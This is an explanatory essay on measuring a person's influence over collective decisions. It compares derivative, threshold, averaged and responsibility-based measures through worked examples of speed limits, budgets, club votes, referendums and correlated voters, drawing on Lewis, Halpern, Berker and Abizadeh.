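A town has speed-limit signs only for 30 and 50 km/h, and the mayor alone decides which to put up. She picks whichever is closer to her ideal point, which is 32, so the limit is 30. If her ideal point rose slightly, the limit would still be 30, so the derivative that measured sensitivity in the earlier examples is 0. By that measure she has no influence over the limit, even though it would be 50 if she wanted 50.

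Napel and Widgrén mention four sizes of change that a measure could use: infinitesimal, fixed, the largest possible, and the smallest that would alter the outcome, which Braham suggested to them. The table applies all four to this mayor, to a mayor who wants 39, and to the mayor's driver, who has no say.

| | Derivative | Effect of raising the ideal point by 5 | Largest possible effect | Smallest change that alters the limit |
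|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor who wants 32 | 0 | 0 | 20 | just over 8 |
| Mayor who wants 39 | 0 | 20 | 20 | just over 1 |
| Driver | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The derivative does not distinguish either mayor from the driver. Averaging it over the whole range, a common remedy when a derivative depends on the starting point and the one *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) proposes, doesn't help here. The derivative is 0 at every ideal point except 40, where it doesn't exist, so its average is 0. Averaging the effect of a fixed step works better. If the mayor's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60, a rise of 1 km/h has a one-in-40 chance of crossing the threshold and moving the limit by 20 km/h, so the average effect is 0.5 km/h. Halving the step halves the average effect, so the sensitivity, which is the average effect divided by the step, stays at 0.5 however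 small the step becomes.

Measuring power by the smallest change in a person's preferences that alters the outcome works well for decisions with thresholds, but badly for decisions that vary smoothly with preferences. Suppose a speed limit were set at the average of 1,000 residents' ideal limits. Any change in one resident's ideal, however tiny, would alter the limit, so by this measure every resident would have the maximum possible power. Yet if one resident's ideal rose by 10 km/h, the limit would rise by only 0.01 km/h.

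Measuring influence by the largest possible effect has the opposite fault, because it ignores how far a person would have to move to produce that effect. Napel and Widgrén consider a version that also lets everyone else's position vary, and they call the result coarse. In that version, the federal government and two provinces in the earlier example would all score 1, because each is pivotal in some case, even though the federal government's Penrose–Banzhaf index is three times each province's.

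Reporting the whole curve, meaning the outcome for each ideal point the person might have, is safer. For the mayor, the limit is 30 for ideal points up to 40 and 50 for higher ones. All the figures in her row follow from this curve, but no single figure is enough to reconstruct it. If we need a single number, it should fit the purpose. A campaigner wants to know how far the mayor's ideal point would have to move to change the limit, while someone drafting a town charter may care more about the largest effect a mayor could have.

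### Direction

On a single scale, an ideal point can only go up or down. When a decision has several parts, the ideal point is a list of numbers and can move in many directions. Suppose a council must spend exactly €10 million on parks and roads. One councillor would like to spend p million on parks and r million on roads, and given what the others want, the result is

parks = 5 + 0.25(p − r)

roads = 5 − 0.25(p − r)

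If she comes to want €1 million more for both parks and roads, nothing changes. If she comes to want €1 million more for parks and €1 million less for roads, parks gain €0.5 million and roads lose as much. If she comes to want €1 million more for parks and her view on roads stays the same, roads still lose €0.25 million.

Napel and Widgrén choose a direction and take the derivative along it. They think an equal shift in every dimension is reasonable if the dimensions are independent. The fixed budget makes them dependent here, and an equal shift is the one direction in which the councillor has no influence. What counts as "equal" can also depend on the units, for example if one dimension is a speed limit and the other a tax rate.

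They mention two alternatives. One is to take the largest effect over all directions, which would detect the councillor's influence. The other is to pick a direction of political interest, such as a general swing towards economically liberal positions. The second seems better whenever somebody has a particular swing in mind.

There may be no evidence about the effects of changing preferences in some directions. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out that several variables can each vary widely while only a few combinations of them occur. For example, if councillors who want more money for parks have always wanted less for roads, the council's records can't show what would happen if one of them wanted more for both.

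### Which changes to count

Averaging over many changes avoids having to choose one, but it requires a probability for each. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the same trade-off for models in general: local methods need no probabilities but apply only at one point, while global methods cover the whole range and usually need them. The choice can matter a great deal, and it affects information-based measures of causal strength as well. Take the mayor who wants 32 and replace her ideal point with a random one:

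- If every value from 20 to 60 is equally likely, half of them are above 40, and the limit rises by 10 km/h on average.
- If we draw from the ideal points of the town's past mayors, and a fifth of them wanted more than 40, it rises by 4 km/h.
- If we allow only shifts of up to 5 km/h, because nobody has ever persuaded her to move further, it does not rise at all.

The uniform distribution suits questions about a town's charter, while the distribution of past preferences suits predictions. But past preferences can hide constraints that nobody has tested. Suppose national law caps speed limits at 50, and mayors in another town can set any limit up to that cap. If none has ever wanted a higher limit, the mayors have full influence under the historical distribution. The cap would reduce their measured influence only once a mayor wanted a higher limit, such as 60.

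Statisticians who study treatments have developed ways to consider only feasible changes. A modified treatment policy changes each person's treatment relative to what it would otherwise have been, instead of setting everyone's to the same value. *Efficient estimation of modified treatment policy effects* (2022) gives a rule that adds a fixed amount to a person's value only if the result stays within the range found among similar people. Researchers have used such rules to study how shorter operations would affect patients' health. Applied to preferences, the rule might raise each resident's ideal speed limit by 10 km/h unless the result exceeded the highest ideal limit among residents of the same age and district.

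For yes-or-no treatments, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, review a method that changes people's chances. Their example is whether therapy and similar services keep people on probation from being arrested again. The usual comparison is between everyone attending and no one attending, but some people must attend as a condition of probation and others almost certainly never will. The method instead multiplies each person's odds of attending by a number δ. If someone's chance was π, it becomes

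δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

We can treat support for a tram line in the same way. With δ = 1.5, a resident whose chance of supporting it was 50% now has a 60% chance. A chance of 1% rises only to 1.5%, and one of 99% to 99.3%. If a third of the residents start at each of these levels, expected support rises from 50% to 53.6%, mostly because of the undecided. Real persuasion is more like this than like making everybody want a tram.

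*Incremental effects for continuous exposures* (2024) extends the idea to quantities by giving more weight to higher values that already occur, without introducing new ones. Say 50% of residents want a speed limit of 30 km/h, 30% want 40 and 20% want 50. If the weight doubles with each step of 10 km/h, the shares become 26%, 32% and 42%, and the average ideal point rises from 37 to 41.6 km/h.

These methods normally assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. In a collective decision everyone shares the outcome, so a researcher would have to compare whole towns instead of individual residents.

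Small shifts are also easier to study. Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, prove that estimating the effect of a slight shift across a population requires weaker assumptions than estimating the effect of setting everyone to a given level, because researchers only need to compare cases that are already close. Towns with 50% and 51% support for a tram are probably alike in other ways, whereas towns with 20% and 80% may differ in wealth, size and much else. But results for small shifts may not hold for large ones. If mayors who want 32 and 33 set the same limit, researchers still can't tell from this what limit a mayor who wants 45 would set.

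### Lewis and the "not-too-distant" alterations

The philosopher David Lewis had to make a similar choice in his theory of causation, which uses "influence" for a relation between any two events, not only between preferences and outcomes. In *Causation as Influence* (2000), one event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would have led to different alterations of the second. An alteration is a version of the event, or a close substitute for it, with every detail of its time and manner specified.

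In one of his examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who always obey the higher rank. If either officer had kept silent, the soldiers would still have advanced, so removing one order at a time reveals no difference between the officers. But if the major had shouted "Retreat!" the soldiers would have retreated, while a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Testing influence only by reversing or removing a preference can miss differences in the same way.

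In a longer version of the paper, Lewis (2004) compares this to wiggling one part of a machine and watching which other parts move. He adds that the degree of influence depends, among other things, on how far apart the resulting alterations are "on average, or at maximum", but he doesn't choose between the two.

The verdicts of Lewis's influence theory depend heavily on its restriction to alterations that are not too distant. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have broken the bottle instead, so his throw influences the shattering unless that alteration is too distant to count. Jovanović, in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, explains that Lewis needs a vague limit that varies from case to case, tight enough to exclude Billy and loose enough to include Suzy.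 But if we adjust the limit until it gives the verdict we expected, the theory no longer supports that verdict.

Lewis admits that the limit can depend on our mood. If a fielder catches a ball heading for a high, thick wall with a window behind it, whether he kept the window from breaking depends on whether we take seriously the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall. Similarly, the mayor who wants 32 has no influence if we treat an ideal point of 41 as too distant to consider, but otherwise she does. To measure influence, we should state the range of changes in advance and in units, such as "up to 10 km/h".

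Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that influencing an event and being a cause of it are different relations, that being a cause depends on what we count as the same event, and that Lewis's theory captures neither relation. The first objection matters little here, because the preference-based definition does not try to identify what caused an outcome. The second still applies in a modified form. If a tram line would open whatever a councillor preferred, but her preference affects whether it opens in May or June, she influences the opening date but not whether the town gets a tram. So we have to specify the outcome as precisely as we specify the change in preference.

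Jonathan Schaffer's counterexample, which Jovanović discusses, shows that it also matters which things we measure the distance between. Pam presses a button that gives Vic an electric shock. Bob sits watching at a large switchboard and would have delivered the same shock if she hadn't. No change in what Pam does would alter the shock, although she caused it. Bob could have changed the shock in many ways by using the switchboard. Paul Noordhof replied that working a switchboard is too distant from watching to count as an alteration of it.

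If we alter Bob's preferences instead of his actions, a small change may be enough to alter the shock. If he had wanted a slightly weaker shock, he would have stopped watching and used the switchboard. He therefore has influence over the shock even on a strict reading of "not too distant".

### How long to wait

Suppose a policy closes a tenth of the gap between itself and public preference each year. If policy is x and the public wants p, next year's policy is

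x + 0.1(p − x)

Policy and preference both start at 0, and then the public comes to want 1. If the public keeps wanting 1, the gap between them after n years is 0.9ⁿ, so policy has reached 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If the public returns to 0 after one year, policy rises to 0.1 and then falls by 10% a year.

| Years after the change | Policy if the change lasts | Policy if it lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
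| 5 | 0.41 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.014 |

The public's sensitivity could be 0.10, 0.88 or almost 0, depending on the time horizon and how long the new preference lasts. After four years, the window Gilens used, a lasting change would have moved policy by 0.34.

In *Dynamic Democracy*, Caughey and Warshaw (2022) found that between 1937 and 2020, when a US state's public became more conservative by one standard deviation (a unit of typical variation), the state's policies became more conservative by 0.08 standard deviations the next year. If the shift in opinion lasted, the effect would eventually reach 0.31 standard deviations on economic policy and 0.24 on cultural policy. A simple comparison between states gave slopes of 0.52 for economic policy and 0.68 for cultural policy.

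Part of that difference is probably due to lasting features of states that affect both opinion and policy, which the yearly estimates control for and the simple comparison does not. The long-run figures also have a weakness, because they assume that policy keeps responding at the same rate. Caughey and Warshaw's own estimates show that the rate can change. Public opinion had essentially no effect on states' economic policies before 1965, but the yearly effect has been 0.12 since 1993.

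### When slowness is a safeguard

A slow response to people's preferences protects against brief changes of mind. Suppose a town owns an old wood, and for one year, during a recession, most residents want to sell the timber. If the council felled all the trees immediately, the wood would be gone by the time the residents changed their minds, but if it could fell only a small part each year, most of the trees would survive.

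A slow response also hurts the public when its change of mind lasts. In the model, policy falls short of what the public wants by 0.9 after one year, 0.81 after two, and so on. These shortfalls add up to 9, the same total as if the government ignored the public completely for nine years and then did exactly what the public wanted. For people who need the policy soon, the delay can amount to having no influence. Parents who want smaller classes get 41% of the change in five years, and by then their children may already have left the school.

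Caughey and Warshaw report that in 2019 a majority in every US state supported laws against housing discrimination based on sexual orientation, but only 23 states had such a law. Caughey told MIT News that policies often differ from what the public wants at a given moment, but that the match gradually improves. That improvement is of some value over decades, but it does not help a tenant whose landlord turns her away this year.

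Three tests help distinguish a safeguard from a lack of influence. First, a safeguard should slow changes in every direction. If a council needs ten years to lower a speed limit and a month to raise one, the delay favours drivers. Second, the delay should suit what is at stake. A slow procedure for felling trees protects a wood, but if the procedure for protecting the wood is also slow, the trees may all be gone before it finishes. Third, the definition of influence applies to the speed itself. Residents partly control the delay if they would get a faster procedure by coming to want one; otherwise, someone else is deciding how long they wait.

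### When policy changes what people want

Over a longer period, people have more time to get used to a policy. Suppose that each year policy still moves a tenth of the way towards what the public wants, and the public now also moves a tenth of the way towards the existing policy. The public starts at 1 and policy at 0, and after one year they are at 0.9 and 0.1. The gap shrinks by a fifth every year, and both approach 0.5. Policy has moved by 0.34 after five years and 0.49 after twenty, compared with 0.41 and 0.88 when the public's preference stayed at 1.

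A "lasting change" can therefore mean different things. We can hold the preference at 1 every year, or raise it once and let it drift. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) describes another option, in which each period's change starts from the value that would have arisen after all the earlier changes. In the example, this could mean adding one unit every year to whatever people would by then have wanted, and both preference and policy would keep rising without limit. We can also ask what would have happened if the public had changed its mind five years later, which is different again because what it wants this year would then depend on what it would have wanted in earlier years.

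Holding the preference at 1 isolates the effect of what people want, as the definition of influence requires. This is also fairly realistic over a few years. Over twenty years, it assumes that the public never adapts, so the resulting 0.88 is a poor forecast of what would follow a real change in preferences. Letting the preference drift gives a better forecast, but the outcome then depends partly on how easily people adapt. A researcher studying the twentieth year would find policy and public opinion in almost perfect agreement, but about half of the original gap would have closed because the public had moved towards the policy.

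## When no single preference makes a difference

Eleven members of a sailing club vote on whether to buy a boathouse. Six votes would be enough, and all eleven vote yes. If one member had been opposed, the club would still have bought the boathouse, by 10–1. The outcome's sensitivity to each member's preference is therefore 0, the same as for a neighbour who has no vote. Yet the eleven members together decided the matter, because nobody else had a say.

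The result is overdetermined, meaning that more than enough happened to bring it about. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of an arsonist who drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, when either alone would have started the fire. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither caused the fire. Most responses to this problem measure something other than influence.

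### The chance of being pivotal

Before a vote, a member's expected influence can be above 0 because the others might split evenly. Her expected influence equals her chance of being pivotal, which is the Penrose–Banzhaf index if everyone else is equally likely to vote either way.

Suppose 1,000,001 people vote in a referendum. One of them is pivotal only if the other million split exactly 500,000 to 500,000. If each of the others votes yes with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of this is

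C × p⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

where C is the number of ways to choose 500,000 people out of a million. When p is 0.5, this is about 1/√(500,000π), or 0.0008. For any other p, we multiply 0.0008 by 4p(1 − p) raised to the power 500,000. At p = 0.51, 4p(1 − p) is 0.9996, which is very close to 1, but 0.9996 multiplied by itself 500,000 times is about 10⁻⁸⁷.

| Probability that each of the others votes yes | Chance of being pivotal |
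|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| 0.501 | 0.0001 |
| 0.505 | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| 0.51 | about 10⁻⁹⁰ |

The chance falls so fast because the number of yes votes among a million independent votes hardly varies. At p = 0.51, the expected number of yes votes among the others is 510,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so a tie is 20 standard deviations away. At p = 0.5, a tie is the most likely result.

The figure of 10⁻⁹⁰ also assumes that we know p exactly, which nobody does before a real referendum. Suppose p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.53. Its average is still 0.51, but the chance of being pivotal is now about 1 in 40,000. Nearly all of that chance comes from cases where p is very close to 0.5. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, as the Shapley–Shubik index assumes, the chance is 1 in 1,000,001.

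Liron and Enoch (2023) explain in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* that voting to change the outcome is rational only if the chance of changing it, multiplied by the significance of the change, exceeds the cost of voting. If the better result is worth €100 to each of a million people, a 1-in-40,000 chance of bringing it about is worth €2,500 to them in total, while a chance of 10⁻⁹⁰ is worth practically nothing.

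The chance of being pivotal measures influence, but it is an average over votes that might have happened. It doesn't help with the sailing club after the vote, because once we know that the other ten members voted yes, the chance that the eleventh was pivotal is 0.

### Dependence under altered circumstances

Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern look for dependence that would appear if circumstances were different. In *Causes and Explanations*, they imagine two people voting on a measure that passes if either supports it. Both do, so neither vote makes a difference. But if one had voted against the measure, the result would have depended on the other's vote. Halpern and Pearl therefore count both votes as causes. In the sailing club, if any five members had voted no, the result would have been 6–5 and any of the other six could have reversed it, so all eleven votes count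 as causes.

In outline, their definition has three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, changing the cause would change the effect. Under the same setting, leaving the cause as it was would still produce the effect, even if we hold events between the two at their actual values.
3. The cause has no superfluous parts.

The last part of the second condition handles cases like the one where Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw does not count as a cause, even though whether the bottle broke would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. His rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole whether or not Billy throws.

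This definition identifies the causes of a result but does not measure influence over the result. The dependence it relies on in the sailing club exists only in a hypothetical 6–5 vote. In the actual vote, the club would have bought the boathouse whatever any one member wanted.

It also has trouble with three candidates, as the philosopher Jonathan Livengood pointed out. Suppose 17 people vote for A, two for B and none for C. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would have led C by nine votes to eight, and one of B's voters could have forced a tie by switching to C. So the votes for B count as causes of A's victory, though they would not if C were not on the ballot. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) suggests treating the votes of firm supporters as fixed, or giving less weight to very abnormal switches. Either change can remove the odd result, but someone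 has to decide whose support is firm.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter rule under which we may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Under this rule, no single vote is a cause at 11–0. Any six votes together are a cause, because all six would have to change to reverse the result. Each vote is therefore part of a cause.

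*What caused what?* (2017) reports that Halpern later decided that votes for B can be parts of causes even under the stricter rule. The paper correctly objects that this breaks the third condition. In a 13–2–0 vote, B would have won if six of A's voters had switched to B, so a vote for B is superfluous in a set that already contains those six votes.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the original definition, a vote is as much a cause at 11–0 as at 6–5. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add degrees. A voter's degree of responsibility for the result is

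1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make her pivotal. At 6–5, each winning voter is already pivotal, so k is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. At 11–0, five others would have to change, so it is 1/6. At 1001–0 it is 1/501. Voters on the losing side have a degree of 0.

A voter's degree of responsibility is different from her chance of making a difference. Suppose yes wins the referendum by 510,001 votes to 490,000. For a yes voter to become pivotal, 10,000 other yes voters would have to switch to no, so her degree of responsibility is 1/10,001. Her influence over this result was 0, and if each of the other voters independently had probability p = 0.51 of voting yes, her chance of being pivotal beforehand was about 10⁻⁹⁰.

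People often have to act without knowing what others will do. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

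Blame in this sense can exceed expected influence. Suppose a club member thinks it equally likely that the other ten will split 5–5 and that they will all vote yes. If she votes yes, her degree of blame for the purchase is

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/6 = 7/12

Her expected influence is only 1/2, which is her chance of being pivotal. The extra 1/12 comes from the case where her preference makes no difference.

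*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people assign responsibility. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so the degree does not measure moral responsibility.

The measure works badly when votes come in blocks. Suppose one shareholder has 1,000 votes, another has one, and both support the same candidate. The small shareholder's preference has no effect on the result, but his degree of responsibility depends on whether the large shareholder was allowed to split her votes. If she was, a 500–500 split would have made him pivotal. That is a single change, so his degree is 1/2. If she was not allowed to split them, his degree is 0.

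Halpern considers several fixes. One is to use 1/2ᵏ instead of 1/(k + 1), which gives each voter 1/32 at 11–0 but still gives the small shareholder 1/2. Another is to use the share of possible changes that would make a voter pivotal. The large shareholder could have voted in 1,000 other ways, and only one of them would make the small shareholder pivotal, so the small shareholder would get 1/1,000. This seems much closer to what most people would say, but it is still more than his influence.

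### Membership in sufficient sets

Legal scholars use a different test for overdetermined cases, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. In the sailing club, any six yes votes were sufficient and any five were not, so every yes vote was a cause. Braham and the philosopher Martin van Hees make causation a matter of degree by counting the sufficient sets a person belongs to. Abizadeh also gives weight to votes that help produce a result without being pivotal, and he calls their contribution partial efficacy.

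Berker (2025), in the draft paper *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, calculates the share of the smallest sufficient sets that include a given winning vote under majority rule. If winning takes m votes and the winner gets n, the share is m/n. At 11–0, there are 462 sets of six votes, and each member belongs to 252 of them, or 6/11. At 6–5, there is only one set, which includes every winning voter.

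This share is a poor guide to influence because it is always above one half under majority rule. If all 1,000,001 people vote yes in the referendum, each person belongs to slightly more than half of the sets, even though she would be pivotal only if 500,000 others changed their votes.

The share does reflect differences in voting weight. Berker imagines a committee of six in which the chair has two votes and the other members have one each. A proposal needs four of the seven votes, and everyone except one ordinary member supports it. The chair belongs to six of the seven smallest sufficient sets, and each of her four allies belongs to four of them. Even so, the chair has no influence over this result, because her allies have enough votes without her.

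Voting rules specify how many votes are sufficient for an outcome, but outside voting it is often unclear what counts as sufficient. Halpern discusses an example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make Claire a cause of it. The legal scholar Richard Wright replies that Pamela must also have been alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that this condition adds nothing, since she dies either way.

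A person whose vote helped decide the outcome may still have had no influence. Suppose five ranchers choose between going on a round-up and staying at the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first stands alone against the other four, the first wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote to stay, so they all go. If the second had voted to stay, the first would have stood alone and they would still have gone, so the second had no influence.

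Halpern thinks the first two votes are the causes, and the sufficiency-based definition in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) gives the same result. But only the first rancher had influence. If the second had wanted to stay, the first would still have won, even with the other four opposed.

### Credit, blame and the decisive vote

In 1999 the philosopher Alvin Goldman used a similar account of causation to argue that citizens have a reason to vote. As Berker describes the argument, every vote for the winner is a partial cause of the victory, however large the margin, because it belongs to some set of votes that was enough to win and would not have been enough without it. People who vote for a good candidate therefore share the credit if that candidate wins.

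Goldman's account fits how people treat judges. If the US Supreme Court rules 6–3, people praise or blame all six justices in the majority, though none was pivotal. But the account fails as a measure of influence for Dahl's chameleon, who would get a share of responsibility for every result even though his preferences never affect his vote.

Berker agrees that every winning vote helps to determine the result, but he thinks it does so without causing the result. If someone is in a room, her presence makes it true that the room is occupied, and philosophers call this non-causal relation grounding. When a second person comes in, the first does not become half as responsible for the fact that the room is occupied. For the same reason, Berker refuses to divide responsibility for an election result into shares.

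He also argues that no vote is ever decisive, even at 3–2, because each of the three winning votes settled the matter only with the help of the other two, and none did more than the others. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, describe the standard view, on which each of these votes is pivotal because the result would have been different if that vote alone had changed. The two claims are compatible, since the result can be sensitive to each of the three votes even if none was more important than the others, and influence requires only sensitivity.

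Berker's account can also give different answers where influence is the same. Suppose Kim and Lee vote on a proposal. Under one rule, it passes if either of them votes yes. Under another, it passes if Kim votes yes, or if Kim votes no and Lee votes yes. These rules always produce the same result. But if both vote yes, Berker holds that Lee's vote helps pass the proposal only under the first rule. Berker may be right about what made the proposal pass, but Lee has the same influence under both rules because Lee's preference makes the same difference.

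### Changing several preferences at once

We can also apply the same definition of influence to groups. A group's joint influence is how much the outcome would change if all its members' preferences changed while everyone else's stayed the same. Any six members of the sailing club had joint influence over the purchase, even though no member had any alone, because it would have failed by six votes to five if those six had opposed it.

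The same approach works for outcomes on a scale. If eleven residents all want a speed limit of 30 km/h and the limit is set at the median preference, changing one resident's preference to 50 would not affect the limit, but changing six would raise it to 50.

The table compares the measures for one winning voter in a vote among eleven people.

| Result | Her influence | Her degree of responsibility | Share of smallest sufficient sets that include her | Smallest group that could have reversed the result |
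|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 8–3 | 0 | 1/3 | 75% | 3 |
| 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 55% | 6 |

In these votes, a voter's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that could have reversed the result. If at least k other voters would have to change their votes to make her pivotal, that group has k + 1 members, including her. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore reflects the influence of a group.

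Joint influence can also be smaller than the sum of individual influences. In a 6–5 vote, the six winning voters each have an influence of 1, for a total of 6, but together they can reverse the result only once.

A joint change can make people seem influential when they are not. Six club members and the neighbour without a vote could have reversed the purchase, but the neighbour would have contributed nothing. We can exclude him by considering only groups in which every member is needed, as Halpern does with causes. That still leaves 462 groups of six in the sailing club, and the vote gives us no reason to single out one of them.

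Whether the outcome changes also depends on how the preferences change. If a proposal is passing 6–5 and a yes voter and a no voter exchange views, it still passes 6–5. If the yes voter instead comes to agree with the no voter, the proposal fails.

Some joint changes are also much more realistic than others. In the referendum that yes won by 510,001 votes to 490,000, any 10,001 yes voters could have reversed the result by changing their minds. If they all belong to a trade union that debates each referendum and usually votes as a bloc, their joint influence shows what the union could have achieved. The same number of yes voters picked at random, all strangers to each other, would have the same joint influence but no way to use it, and nothing is likely to change all their minds at once.

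## Correlated preferences and counterfactuals that rewrite the past

People can vote alike without ever discussing how to vote, because the same upbringing, income or language has shaped what they want. The political scientist Sean Ingham and the philosopher Niko Kolodny imagine an extreme case in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (2023). A place with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters regularly holds referendums on white supremacy. Every time, all the white voters support it and all the black voters oppose it. Nobody remembers a different result or expects one.

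The black voters are a persistent minority and clearly have a complaint, but it is less clear whether part of it is that each of them has less influence than each white voter. White supremacy would still have passed by 2,000,000 votes to 1,000,001 if one white voter had opposed it, and by 2,000,002 to 999,999 if one black voter had supported it. The result's sensitivity to each person's preference is therefore 0. The Penrose–Banzhaf index doesn't distinguish between black and white voters either, because it doesn't depend on people's actual preferences. Barry's and Dowding's distinction between power and luck suggests that the black voters are unlucky but no less powerful.

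### The power of numbers

Abizadeh disagrees, arguing that people gain power from being among others who are disposed to act as they would, even if they have no power over those others. He calls this the power of numbers. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, he gives black Americans and French-speaking Canadians as examples of people who would have less voting power than others even if their votes had equal weight. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) concludes that political equality sometimes requires institutions such as federalism, which limit what a national majority can do.

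His measure of voting power gives a winning vote some credit even if it was not pivotal. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, interpret this credit, called partial efficacy, as the outcome of a random walk. Start from the votes as people cast them and take votes away from the winning side one at a time, at random. A winning voter's score is the probability that she becomes pivotal before her own vote goes. With five voters and majority rule, the scores are:

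- 1 at 3–2, because she is already pivotal.
- 3/4 at 4–1, because three times out of four the first vote to go is someone else's, which makes her pivotal.
- 3/5 at 5–0, because her vote has to survive two steps, and 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5.

If winning takes m votes and the winning side has n, each winning vote scores m/n, which is also Berker's share of the smallest sufficient sets. A losing vote scores 0. A person's voting power is her average score over every possible combination of votes, weighted by probability.

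In the referendum, winning takes 1,500,001 votes, so each white voter scores about 0.75 and each black voter scores 0. These scores reflect the votes people cast, but power also depends on how they could have voted. If everyone else votes as before, a black voter who switches to yes joins the winning side and scores about 0.75, while a white voter who switches to no scores 0. Each voter therefore has one option worth about 0.75 and one worth 0, and the remaining difference between the two voters is less than one part in a million.

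### Would the others have voted differently?

Abizadeh's thesis therefore requires that other people's votes would have changed along with the voter's own. Ingham and Kolodny look for a reason to believe this. It is not enough that all the white voters are certain to vote alike. Two newspapers may both be certain to report a scandal, but if one had not reported it, the other still would have. The reason also can't be that voters sway one another, since the power of numbers is supposed to exist without that, and we can rule it out by assuming that everyone votes secretly and at the same time.

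The remaining option is to backtrack, changing the past along with the voter's preference. If this white voter had opposed white supremacy, the argument goes, something in the society must have turned white people in general against it, so he would still have been on the winning side. If a black voter had supported it, the same social divisions would have put the white voters on the other side, and she would still have lost. Supporting and opposing white supremacy now both score about 0.75 for the white voter and 0 for the black voter.

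Even if we allow the past to change, it may not change in this way. Suppose the white voter often talks about racial justice with a colleague. If he had voted no, the most likely reason might be that these conversations changed his mind, which would have left the other 2,000,000 white voters as they were. If a thousand others had also changed their minds, white supremacy would still have passed easily. The power of numbers depends on which of these histories is more likely, but the black voters' complaint does not seem to depend on this.

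Ingham and Kolodny's main objection is that backtracking implies that people have powers they obviously lack. Suppose Jones reads the weather forecast at breakfast and prays for rain on exactly those mornings when it predicts rain. If he had not prayed this morning, we might say, the forecast would have been dry, so the weather would probably have stayed dry too, and by that reasoning Jones can make it rain.

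Praying for rain doesn't cause rain, just as pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm. Someone who uses backtracking infers from a change in the prayer that its cause also changed. They therefore get the same answer as if they had compared the afternoons after prayer with the others, and they mistake a correlation for an effect.

In their second case, a boss threatens to fire any worker who votes for a union if the proposal fails, and everyone votes against it. Perhaps a given worker would have voted for it only if there had been no threat. Without the threat, the others would have voted for it too, and it would have passed. A backtracking measure therefore counts her as able, together with the others, to pass the proposal. Ingham and Kolodny call this "a cruel joke in the mouth of the boss".

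### The same correlation from different causes

Correlated votes can affect influence even without backtracking, but their effect depends on what produced the correlation. In *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, the philosophers Bovens and Beisbart (2007) imagine a court of Justices Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg that decides by majority. Each justice is equally likely to vote yes or no. Scalia and Thomas agree 90% of the time, and Ginsburg votes independently of them. To measure a justice's influence, Bovens and Beisbart start with the votes that are likely given that justice's actual vote, reverse that vote, and change only the other votes that it causes.

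Suppose Scalia votes no. Thomas then votes yes with probability 0.1 and Ginsburg with probability 0.5, so the proposal passes with probability 0.05. If Thomas copies Scalia, reversing Scalia's vote makes Thomas likely to vote yes too, and the chance of passing rises to 0.95. Scalia's influence is the difference, 0.9. If the two agree only because they share an ideology, Thomas remains likely to vote no, so the chance of passing rises to 0.55 and Scalia's influence is 0.5.

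| | Influence if Thomas copies Scalia | Influence if they share an ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Scalia | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Thomas | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ginsburg | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sharing an ideology with Thomas does not increase Scalia's influence, which would also be 0.5 if they voted independently. A backtracking measure would give him 0.9 in both columns. The shared ideology does reduce Ginsburg's influence, because her vote matters only when the other two disagree. If they always agreed, her influence would be 0 and theirs would still be 0.5 each. Bovens and Beisbart accept that someone might reasonably say Scalia gains influence from having an ally. If we divide each justice's influence by the total for the court, his share rises from a third when all three are independent to a half when he and Thomas always agree.

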